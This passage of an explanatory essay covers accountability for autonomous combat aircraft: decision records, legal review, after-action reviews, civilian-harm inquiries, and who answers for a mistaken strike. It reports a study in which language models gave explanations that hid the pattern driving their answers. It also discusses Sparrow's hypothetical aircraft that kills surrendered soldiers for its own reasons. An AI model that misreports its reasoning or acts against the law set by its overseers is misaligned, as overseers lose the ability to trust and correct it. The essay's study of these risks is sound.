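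The picture was on the screen for 11 seconds, but the flight lead was also flying a fighter and may have looked at it for two seconds. Display time is therefore only an upper limit on how long anyone considered the evidence.

### Missing and misleading records

Aircraft 2 should send each log entry soon after the decision it records, because the log may be lost if an enemy shoots the aircraft down. The entry for minute 20, with its two pictures, might need only 400 kilobytes, which a link carrying 100 kilobits a second could send in 32 seconds. The video should stay aboard, because 90 minutes of it at 5 megabits a second comes to about 3.4 gigabytes, far too much for a poor link. Even short transmissions may help an enemy locate the aircraft. Aircraft 3 can't send anything after its link fails at minute 50. If it then fired under a pre-delegated authority and crashed, investigators might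 never learn what its sensors had recorded, which is another reason to keep such authorities rare.

An explanation that software generates afterwards is a different kind of evidence from a trace, because it is new text and may not describe the original calculation. A language model can do this fluently, for example when giving a reason for reporting a lorry as a launcher. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Newer models may do better, but an investigator should still test the explanation. If the explanation cites a missile tube, the investigator can remove the tube from the picture and run the same version of the software again. If it still reports a launcher, the explanation was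 wrong or incomplete.

Such a test requires a sealed copy of the exact software version, its settings and the original sensor data, but not the vendor's secret source code. The American programme has an advantage because the government owns the standard for connecting mission software to the aircraft. A recorder at that connection could store everything that goes in and out of the software, whoever wrote it. Finding out why the software made an error may still require access to the source code, so an air force should secure that access in the contract before it pays.

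Records are also less convincing when the unit under review controls them. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the American unit behind a 2019 air strike near Baghuz, in Syria, had also made the first assessment of civilian deaths. An Army review in 2022 found reporting failures but no deliberate concealment. Automatically copying records to a custodian outside the unit would make suspicions of concealment easier to settle. Each entry can also carry a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that altering or deleting an entry later leaves a mismatch. Neither measure stops a unit from switching off the recorder, so commanders should have to explain any gap in the record.

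### Rules on traceability

The Pentagon's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. It also repeats a 2020 principle that AI should be "traceable", meaning that these personnel understand how it was developed and how it operates. But the directive doesn't list what an aircraft must store about each decision. An air force could comply by documenting the system's design thoroughly, without recording what the flight lead saw during a mission. The Senate's draft defence bill would require records of the data and logic behind a weapon's choice of targets, which is closer to what an investigator needs.

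President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI helps keep the "software version" field in a decision record reliable. According to the White House, no company should be able to make material changes to an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which includes analysis and recovery after a malfunction, but its public text never uses the term again or makes anyone responsible for that work.

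Compliance with the Pentagon's existing guidance is uneven. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the congressional watchdog, counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department. The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the division that helps teach these guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and was unlikely to fill the rest.

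Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee this work within the ministry's main organisations and report on it in *Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025).

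NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021, including "explainability and traceability". The principles don't prescribe a format for decision records, and each country applies them through its own rules. Investigators could therefore have trouble combining the two countries' records if an American flight lead directs a British aircraft.

### Legal review before use

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. It binds Britain, Australia and China. The United States and Turkey haven't joined the protocol, but American policy requires a similar legal review. Outsiders seldom see the results. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment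 on any particular weapon.

Three American requirements are easy to confuse:

- Lawyers must review the planned purchase or modification of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.
- Senior Pentagon officials must also approve most autonomous weapons.
- Testers must check that software changes made after a weapon's first operational tests haven't weakened critical safety features.

A CCA that needs a person's approval for every shot doesn't need the senior approval, but it must still meet the other two requirements. If a planner wants to give permission in advance, calling "launchers in the search area" a specific target group doesn't remove the need for senior approval, because the directive's glossary excludes general classes of targets and even a single model of tank or aircraft. Under American rules, then, the air component commander's signature wouldn't be enough to let aircraft 3 hunt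 for one model of launcher without a person approving each shot. Senior officials would first have to approve that use of the aircraft, unless the requirement was waived.

An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The word "substantially" leaves much to judgement, and small updates can add up. Suppose each update changes the software's output in one randomly chosen test scene out of 100. No single update looks substantial, but after 20 updates the output will differ from the approved version's in about 18 scenes. Testers should compare each update with the last reviewed version as well as with the version just before it.

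A sensible rule would require reopening the legal review whenever an update changes which objects the software recognises as targets, how it ranks them, when it may fire, or how a person gives permission. The rule should also cover changes to what the operator sees, since moving the picture of the two people to a second screen could affect the decision as much as a new algorithm. A repair to the fuel gauge wouldn't normally require a new review.

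Software updates are likely to come faster. New Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect in September 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). The directive itself calls for algorithms that engineers can reprogram rapidly to correct unintended behaviour. If a fix is urgent, the air force could fly the aircraft unarmed with the new version while lawyers and testers examine it.

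### Compliance by design

Reviewers have an easier job if developers consider the law from the start, an approach the Lieber Institute calls "compliance by design". Developers turn legal duties into safeguards, such as a boundary the aircraft can't cross or a way to abort an attack. They also document their choices so lawyers can see how the law influenced each one.

Anduril tests its Lattice software in simulations, some of which include real hardware, and then in flights that combine real and simulated aircraft. Lattice shows data from many sensors on one display so that operators can check its recommendations. Shield AI tests Hivemind in similar ways, and Hivemind's runtime monitors produce logs that reviewers can audit. The main evidence for Collins's Sidekick software is the four-hour flight in February 2026.

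This account relies largely on what developers say about their own systems. It includes no independent error rates, sample logs or results of a legal review. The YFQ-44A switched between Lattice and Hivemind in mid-air, but that is little evidence of whether either program can distinguish a launcher from a timber lorry.

The Lieber Institute warns against assuming consistent compliance. Its concerns include overtrust, the difficulty of validating secret algorithms under jamming, operators' need for continuing training, and the risk that lawyers won't see enough of the software.

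Some legal duties are also easier to program in advance than others. Programmers can make an aircraft stay at least 3 kilometres from a village, but they can't decide in advance whether the deaths of two people beside a launcher would be excessive, because that depends partly on how many lives the launcher threatens at the port.

### After-action reviews

The people who planned and flew a mission hold an after-action review to learn from it. They compare what they intended with what happened and decide what to change. They should hold a review even when nothing went wrong, because a mission can succeed by luck despite a dangerous fault.

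The records for these reviews must include proposals that people rejected. Suppose the software reports 100 launchers with a confidence of about 0.88, but only 60 are real. Flight leads and targeting officers accept 62 reports, of which 57 are correct. A unit that stores only the accepted reports will find that 92% were correct and may conclude that the software hardly needs checking. But only 60% of all the software's reports were correct, and the accepted ones were more accurate because people had filtered out most of the errors. The unit can discover this only if somebody later finds out what the rejected vehicles were, which is tedious work.

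CSIS wants forces to do systematic analysis after missions so that they know where software fails before they give it more autonomy. Hayhurst and colleagues would give data access to the commander who uses the aircraft and to the specialists who study its performance, including intelligence staff at home. They also want electronic-warfare experts near the front to update the aircraft directly, without relying on vulnerable data links. That would help against an enemy who changes radar signals every week, but an overnight software change may also alter what the lawyers reviewed, so the front-line team should have a written list of permitted changes.

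People speak more freely in these reviews if what they say can't end their careers. After a serious accident, the US Air Force typically runs a safety investigation that protects witnesses' confidential statements, and a separate accident investigation that gathers its own evidence for a public report. Air forces could use the same arrangement for autonomous aircraft, but both investigations should receive the decision records. Promising to keep a pilot's statements confidential doesn't justify withholding the record of what the tablet displayed.

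### Inquiries into harm

Investigators looking into harm try to establish what happened to particular people and whether anyone broke the law or the rules. Their inquiry may start with a report from a family, a hospital or a journalist, because an aircraft's camera can't show who was inside a building. The investigators should be independent of the unit involved and have the power to demand its records.

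A US plan from August 2022 set out 133 actions to reduce and respond to civilian harm, according to the Department of War Inspector General (2026). Just Security notes that it required regional and other joint commands to have staff who could assess such harm. By February 2025 the Pentagon had hired staff, issued policies and opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but the plan was still incomplete. A data system was due that October.

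Hegseth then cut the programme against the advice of senior officers, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the centre went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the inspector general found the cuts may be illegal, because Congress had required the programme by law.

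The Pentagon also stopped funding a database of civilian harm. On the day the inspector general's report came out in May, the top American commander in the Iran war said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The database could have helped corroborate such reports. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that the retreat has contributed to more civilian casualties and left victims with no way to obtain amends. In August, Defense One reported that the reaction to civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration.

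The centre has also been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. It could save nine people a lot of reading. But if the assistant relies on the same image labels as the targeting software, it may repeat the original mistake and appear to confirm it. An inquiry into the truck should start with the images and evidence on the ground, and look at the software's labels afterwards.

### Opening a review and grounding an aircraft

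The invented mission could divide the rights over reviews like this:

| Review | Who may open it | Who may see the record | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | The service's weapons lawyers, or testers who find a significant change | Lawyers, testers and cleared technical experts | Lawyers approve, limit or refuse a use |
| After-action review | The unit, after every mission | Crews and analysts; the vendor sees what its software received and produced | The unit changes its training or requests new software |
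| Inquiry into harm | An officer outside the mission's chain of command, on a credible report from anyone | Investigators see everything; families and the public get the findings, with secrets removed | Investigators can suspend armed flights for 48 hours and recommend longer limits |

The vendor should be required to report faults but should not install fixes without approval. A service official responsible for the aircraft's safety should approve each change after any legal review and tests it requires.

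As with an abort, grounding aircraft should be easier to order than to reverse. The unit's commander could ground its own aircraft at once, and the service's safety official could ground every aircraft of that type. Lifting the order should require a written explanation of the fault and evidence that the repair works. In wartime, the air component commander may decide that keeping the aircraft on the ground is more dangerous than flying them, but should be able to overrule the safety official only in writing, for a limited time, and with a copy to the investigators.

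The air force also has options short of grounding every aircraft. It could forbid armed flights but let the aircraft keep searching, or it could replace version 4.2 of the mission software with another company's package and keep flying the same jets. Changing the package wouldn't help if the fault lay in a map that both packages use, so investigators need to trace the error before anyone announces that the aircraft are safe.

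## Accountability for errors

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to somebody who can impose consequences, and to accept those consequences. Suppose an inquiry into the invented mission confirms that a missile from one of the four aircraft destroyed the civilian truck and killed its driver. The decision records show who did what, but people may still disagree about who should answer for it, partly because "responsible" has at least five meanings:

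- Causal responsibility belongs to whatever brought about the harm. A software fault can cause a death, although it can't answer for one.
- Moral responsibility means deserving blame. Devitt writes that this takes autonomy, knowledge, the capability to decide and consequences that the person could reasonably foresee.
- Criminal responsibility requires a court to prove an offence. For most war crimes, prosecutors must show that the accused acted deliberately or, in some courts, recklessly. An honest mistake is rarely enough, even if it was careless.
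- Disciplinary responsibility comes from an armed force's own rules, and the penalty may be a reprimand or the loss of a post. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none.
- State responsibility is a country's duty to make good the harm its forces do when they break international law. It doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual.

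A flight lead who fires at a truck after thoroughly checking intelligence that turns out to be false has helped cause the resulting death but may deserve no blame. One who fires without looking at the picture deserves blame and probably discipline, but might still escape a criminal conviction.

Ray Ramos, a platoon leader whose men fired on the wrong location in Afghanistan, recalls immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He could say this because he knew that he had made the decision and why. A flight lead might find this harder if software had chosen the aircraft, the angle and the picture on the tablet.

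### Command responsibility

Officers often use "command responsibility" to mean that a commander answers for everything a unit does. A ship's captain may lose command after the ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep at the time. In criminal law the phrase has a narrower meaning. A superior can be criminally responsible for a subordinate's crime if the superior had effective control of the subordinate, knew or should have known about the crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

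The International Criminal Court can hold military commanders responsible for crimes they "should have known" about. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the test is instead whether superiors had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a crime was happening or about to happen. A commander who deliberately avoided asking might therefore escape responsibility more easily under the protocol.

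Distance from the troops can also help a commander's defence. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. Its appeal judges acquitted him two years later. The majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating troops in another country.

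Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't form criminal intent in the legal sense or stand trial. If aircraft 2 attacks the truck by itself, there is no crime for the commander to have prevented or punished. Read literally, the doctrine covers crimes by the flight lead and the targeting officer, but not an attack the aircraft makes by itself.

Command responsibility can still apply in some cases. Suppose the records show a flight lead approving 20 shots, each within a second of the request, and the air component commander reads them and does nothing. If the flight lead then recklessly kills civilians, the commander may be liable under that doctrine. A commander who sends an aircraft into a crowded town, knowing that it can't tell lorries from launchers, may also be directly guilty of an indiscriminate attack. The prosecutor then doesn't need to show that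 a subordinate committed a crime, but does have to prove what the commander knew. A commander who should have known that the software was faulty, but didn't, is likely to escape liability.

The Lieber Institute suggests that a pilot's supervision of an autonomous wingman resembles effective control of a subordinate, because the pilot directs something whose behaviour contributes to the attack. An investigator could ask whether the pilot understood the system's alerts and overrode a doubtful classification, and whether the commander set suitable limits before the flight.

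The other two conditions also have to be adapted to machines. Preventing a machine's error means testing it, limiting it or grounding it. Punishment has no obvious equivalent for a machine, but a commander can report the fault and withdraw the software. As for knowledge, a commander whose aircraft reported timber lorries as launchers on three earlier flights can't claim that the fourth time was unforeseeable. An air force could adopt this standard for discipline now. Criminal courts shouldn't adopt it by analogy, because people are entitled to know beforehand what counts as a crime. Legislators would have to put it into law first.

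### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines which learn can do harm for which nobody deserves blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't mistaken them for anything else. It attacks for a reason of its own, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

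1. People deserve blame for harm only if they had enough knowledge and control to prevent it.
2. The operator could not foresee what the machine would do.
3. The programmer did not choose it.
4. The commander did not control it.
5. Nobody can punish the machine.
6. So nobody can justly answer for the deaths.
7. A just war requires that somebody can answer for them, so it is wrong to use such a weapon.

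Matthias stops at the sixth step. He thinks society won't realistically give up learning machines and will have to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow goes on to the seventh.

**The operator.** Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, there is a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Few people would blame the technician. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns from its own pictures which ground is easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, its decision to drive there came from experience it gathered on Mars, which neither the operator nor the programmer had seen.

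But people can be to blame without foreseeing the exact event. A driver who ignores worn brakes is to blame for a crash even without knowing whom the car would hit. Similarly, an officer who knows that the software wrongly fires at one harmless vehicle in a thousand can foresee that a long mission may kill somebody. Matthias could reply that this makes the officer answerable only for taking an unreasonable risk. That is true, but the law treats most dangerous work the same way. An air force can make the risk easier to know by freezing the software before each mission, so that the aircraft runs the version the testers checked.

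In Matthias's account, the programmer can say that the learning method was suitable and the code was correct. Software that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors to learn, so an error doesn't prove that anyone programmed it badly. Sparrow likewise thinks that the more autonomous a machine is, the less responsible its makers are for what it does.

Programmers still choose the training data, the reward and the tests, and somebody at the company decides that the product is ready. Matthias accepts that the maker of a learning lift might be at fault for selling it without proper warnings. Fault is harder to assign when hundreds of people may have contributed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the difficulty grows as people and technology share tasks in complex systems. However, being unable to tell which of 200 engineers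 was careless does not mean that none of them was. Better records and a named official who approves each version would make it easier to find out who was responsible.

A commander may not control everything an autonomous aircraft does, but does decide whether to send it, where, for how long and with which weapons. Devitt argues that commanders can remain responsible without constant direct control. This seems right if the commander understands the aircraft well enough to make informed decisions, but is less convincing if the commander took responsibility for 30 aircraft after a ten-minute briefing.

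Some philosophers would go further and have a senior person agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machines do. The truck driver's relatives would then at least know who was answerable. But a general who had taken every reasonable precaution would be accepting undeserved blame, much like a scapegoat. Such an agreement makes more sense as a basis for requiring someone to explain the error and pay compensation than for sending them to prison.

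The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the premise that an autonomous machine's errors would leave no appropriate subject for punishment. A future machine with interests of its own might be able to suffer a penalty and understand why it was imposed. There is little reason to think current mission software could. Engineers can retrain or delete that software, which may prevent further deaths, but it isn't clear that this would mean anything to people mourning those already killed.

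*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the argument more broadly and finds nothing wrong in principle with fully autonomous weapons. One reply to the argument is that if the aircraft really made a decision, it may be able to answer for it, and if it didn't, its behaviour resulted from human decisions and humans should answer for it. Sparrow expects even very advanced machines to fall between these two cases, independent enough to excuse the people around them but not enough like people to take the blame. That is possible, but it is much easier to imagine for his vengeful robot than for software that chooses between circling a launcher and searching the north.

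Sparrow defends the last step by appealing to respect. He writes that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them, and that the relatives of the dead are owed the name of whoever is responsible and the reason for the killing. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which no one is to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

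A hard case for this principle is a weapon that kills fewer people. Suppose human crews would wrongly kill ten civilians in a campaign, with somebody to blame each time, and autonomous aircraft would kill two, with nobody to blame. Most people living near the targets would presumably prefer the autonomous aircraft. Sparrow could answer that commanders who never have to answer for deaths will eventually become careless, and the aircraft will then kill twenty civilians instead of two. That fear is reasonable, but it depends on facts about armies that the principle alone can't settle. *Autonomous Killer Drones* (2016) applies his argument to drones that make their own choices, and also rejects it.

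Sparrow concedes that the dilemma doesn't arise while a human has to approve every use of lethal force, though he expects the pressure for speed to end that practice. His argument is therefore weak against an aircraft that needs the flight lead's permission for each shot. It is stronger against permission given in advance, and gets stronger as that permission covers a larger area, a longer time and more shots.

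### Moral crumple zones

Besides leaving a gap in responsibility, an institution may blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when the system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even one who barely controlled it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

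One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft that could still fly. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at cruising altitude, and they had to take over without reliable speed readings.

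In the invented mission, the flight lead is the person most likely to be blamed, perhaps unfairly, because the flight lead's name is on the approval and "pilot error" is a shorter explanation than an account of how a tablet came to display an old picture. An inquiry should therefore ask whether the flight lead had the information, the time and a working means to act differently. If no human could have reacted in time, whoever decided to make a human the safeguard is responsible for the failure.

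People can also use the idea to excuse too much. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her properly, and investigators criticised the company's safety culture, but the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Holding both the company and the driver to account would have been fairer than excusing the driver.

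Military inquiries sometimes clear the people closest to an error. American investigators found that the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had not been negligent. An air force may prefer to blame a procedure, because doing so embarrasses fewer people and leaves no one to appeal the finding. The risk that nobody is held accountable therefore deserves at least as much attention as the risk that the nearest person is blamed by default.

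### Five ways to destroy the same truck

The following versions of the invented mission differ only in the mistake made. In each, a missile destroys the same truck and kills the same driver.

| Mistake | What happened | Who answers first | Who may share the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad objective | The air component commander orders attacks on every lorry on the port road and assures the staff that civilians have left, despite a report that they haven't | Air component commander | Targeting officer, if the same report had reached that desk |
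| Careless validation | The targeting officer relies on aircraft 2's picture and label. An image from last week would have shown the truck delivering flour | Targeting officer | A commander who gave one officer far more targets than anyone could check |
| Retasking that skipped a check | The duty officer sends aircraft 4 to a valley outside the search area without getting a fresh validation, and the flight lead fires under the old one | Duty officer and flight lead | The official who accepted a tablet that still marked the target as valid |
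| Missed abort | The truck stops beside a real launcher 30 seconds before the shot. The ground operator notices but waits for the flight lead to react | Ground operator | Flight lead, if the truck was on the tablet; a commander who punished the last mistaken abort |
| Faulty update | New software attaches a launcher's picture to the truck's position. Both officers check the picture carefully | The official who approved the update | The vendor, if it knew about the fault or concealed a change |

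The commander's choice of objective comes closest to a crime, because the commander had been warned about civilians and ordered the attacks anyway. The targeting officer can't use the order as a defence, because validating a target includes checking that the attack is lawful. An officer who had no reason to doubt the commander's assurance has a much better defence.

In the retasking case, the duty officer had to obtain a new validation, and the flight lead had to confirm that nothing had changed since the old one. Both skipped their checks, and either check would have saved the driver. Each should answer in full for the check they skipped. The blame should not be divided between them, because each could then argue that the other deserved a larger share.

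Whether the ground operator is to blame for the missed abort depends on how long before the shot the truck arrived. If the operator needs 15 seconds to stop the shot, 30 seconds is enough. Had the truck arrived only ten seconds before the shot, nobody could have stopped it, and blaming the operator would be unfair.

The two officers in the last version did their jobs properly, so investigators have to look at people who took no part in the mission. The official should answer for the error if an ordinary test would have exposed the fault. The vendor may be harder to hold liable, at least in American courts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which concerned a Marine who drowned in a helicopter with an allegedly defective escape hatch, the Supreme Court protected contractors if their equipment met reasonably precise specifications that the government had approved and they had warned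 the government about dangers that only they knew of. A vendor that disclosed the risk might therefore not be liable, and investigators would have to return to the official who accepted it.

If the vendor disclosed everything, the official ordered thorough tests and the fault still went undetected, perhaps nobody deserves blame, even though the driver's family has lost just as much as in the other four versions. This is a real responsibility gap, though much smaller than the one Sparrow described.

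### The Kabul strike of August 2021

People made every important decision in the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, and investigators knew who they were. The case therefore tests whether a clear chain of human decision-makers is enough for accountability.

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport, and American forces expected another attack. They followed Zemarai Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, because he drove a white Toyota Corolla like the one in their intelligence and was loading containers into it. The containers held drinking water, according to Ghassim in *Kabul Drone Strike Survivors Give First Interview in the U.S*. The missile hit the car in the family's courtyard as children ran out to meet him, killing three men and seven children.

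General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, at first called the strike in Afghanistan "righteous". The military had known within hours that civilians were dead, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. The Pentagon took almost three weeks to admit that it had hit the wrong man, and did so only after an investigation by The New York Times. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, then apologised and accepted full responsibility at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

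Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the main inquiry. His team interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had been directly involved. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises his findings. The people involved had watched the car for eight hours and sincerely believed it was an imminent threat, but they were wrong about the car and about who was near it. He blamed errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as supporting what one already believes. He found no violation of the law of war. He recommended steps against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike and a review of how forces check for civilians.

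*Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, by Kaufman and Liebermann, reports that the inquiry also found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch, which the people conducting the strike had not seen. Two minutes would have been ample time to abort if someone had been assigned to look only for civilians.

Said left it to commanders to decide on any lesser penalties. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of US Special Operations Command, for recommendations. They proposed changes to procedures but made no recommendation for or against discipline, and Austin accepted their proposals. His spokesman, John Kirby, confirmed on 13 December 2021 that nobody would be punished, according to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Press Secretary John F. Kirby Holds a Press Briefing*. Kirby argued that the process had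 broken down without negligence, misconduct or poor leadership, and that people had acted under a real threat with little time.

This defence has some merit. Punishing people for every honest mistake would encourage them to hide mistakes, and investigators who had two months to study a video shouldn't expect a crew watching it live to see everything they did. But people can deserve discipline without having committed a crime, and somebody is still responsible for a broken process. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that Said described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. Simple arithmetic shows how such a breakdown can look like nobody's fault.

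Suppose five people check each proposed strike, and each independently catches half of the mistakes. About 3% of mistakes get past all five. If one person becomes careless and catches only a quarter, the figure rises only to about 5%. If all five become that careless, it rises to 24%, yet each can honestly say that their own lapse made little difference. The person in charge of the whole process, normally a commander, should answer for this nearly eightfold increase.

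Human Rights Watch (2022) complained that the military had "graded its own homework". That is a little unfair to Said, whose team was independent of the people who conducted the strike and didn't rely on earlier reviews. The criticism applies better to the later decision on discipline, which went to two commanders, including McKenzie, whose own command had carried out the strike. Outsiders also found it hard to check the investigations. Said's full report was secret, and The New York Times had to sue to obtain 66 partly blacked-out pages of Central Command's earlier investigation, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

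An air force could therefore assign every right over an autonomous aircraft, keep excellent records and still hold nobody to account. To hold people to account, it would also have to have an official outside the responsible command decide on discipline, set a deadline for that decision, and require published reasons if the official decides to do nothing. McKenzie accepted responsibility, which is more than many generals do, but he faced no visible consequences.

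### Paying without proof of fault

The Pentagon promised Ahmadi's family condolence payments and help to leave Afghanistan. Kirby said the payments were delayed because officials wanted to be sure the money reached the right people and only them. The family still hadn't received the money in May 2023, according to The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* (2023). By autumn 2024 several relatives had settled in the United States, where they told Ghassim that they were living on food stamps and had still received no payment.

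Such payments are voluntary and are not an admission of fault. Congress allows the Pentagon to spend $3 million a year on them, but the department told Ghassim that it had made only one since 2020. Brian Finucane, a former State Department adviser, said that victims would find it very difficult to sue instead.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed requiring states to pay for harm caused by their weapons. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she argued that an autonomous weapon could cause a serious violation of the law of war even if nobody had acted deliberately or recklessly. No one could then be convicted of a crime, but the state that used the weapon could still be made to pay. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, whether or not the attack was lawful. Many countries already impose liability without fault for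 some dangerous activities. For example, a company that blasts rock may have to pay for damage to a nearby roof even if it took every precaution.

These payments would close the part of the accountability gap that matters most to many families. If they were large enough, they would also give governments a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose a software fix costs $1 million and would prevent two civilian deaths a year. At $5,000 a death, the fix would save the government $10,000 a year and take 100 years to pay for itself. At $1 million a death, it would take six months.

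Crootof's scheme is meant to work alongside prosecution and discipline. Critics can fairly worry that a rich country would treat the payments as a licence to kill carelessly, but that objection would be more serious if payment replaced those penalties. The bigger practical problem is that governments would have to agree to the scheme, and states that refuse to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons are unlikely to volunteer to pay unlimited compensation.

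A government that sets up a compensation scheme may still be slow to pay. More than 100 Afghans have applied to Australia's scheme for war victims, but it had paid nobody by October 2026 (Rahmati, *Australia Has Yet to Pay Afghan War Victims Compensation*, 2026). The United Nations concluded that most civilian victims of the 2001–2021 war in Afghanistan had received no justice, reparation or even acknowledgement (AFP, *Afghanistan war victims left 'without justice', UN says*, 2026).

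Dropping the need to prove fault would remove one cause of delay, but claimants would still have to prove their identity and whose weapon hit them. For autonomous aircraft, it should be fairly easy to prove whose weapon it was, because the launch log records where each missile went. A claims office with its own budget and a deadline could pay the truck driver's family within weeks, while investigators were still working out which of the five mistakes had killed him.
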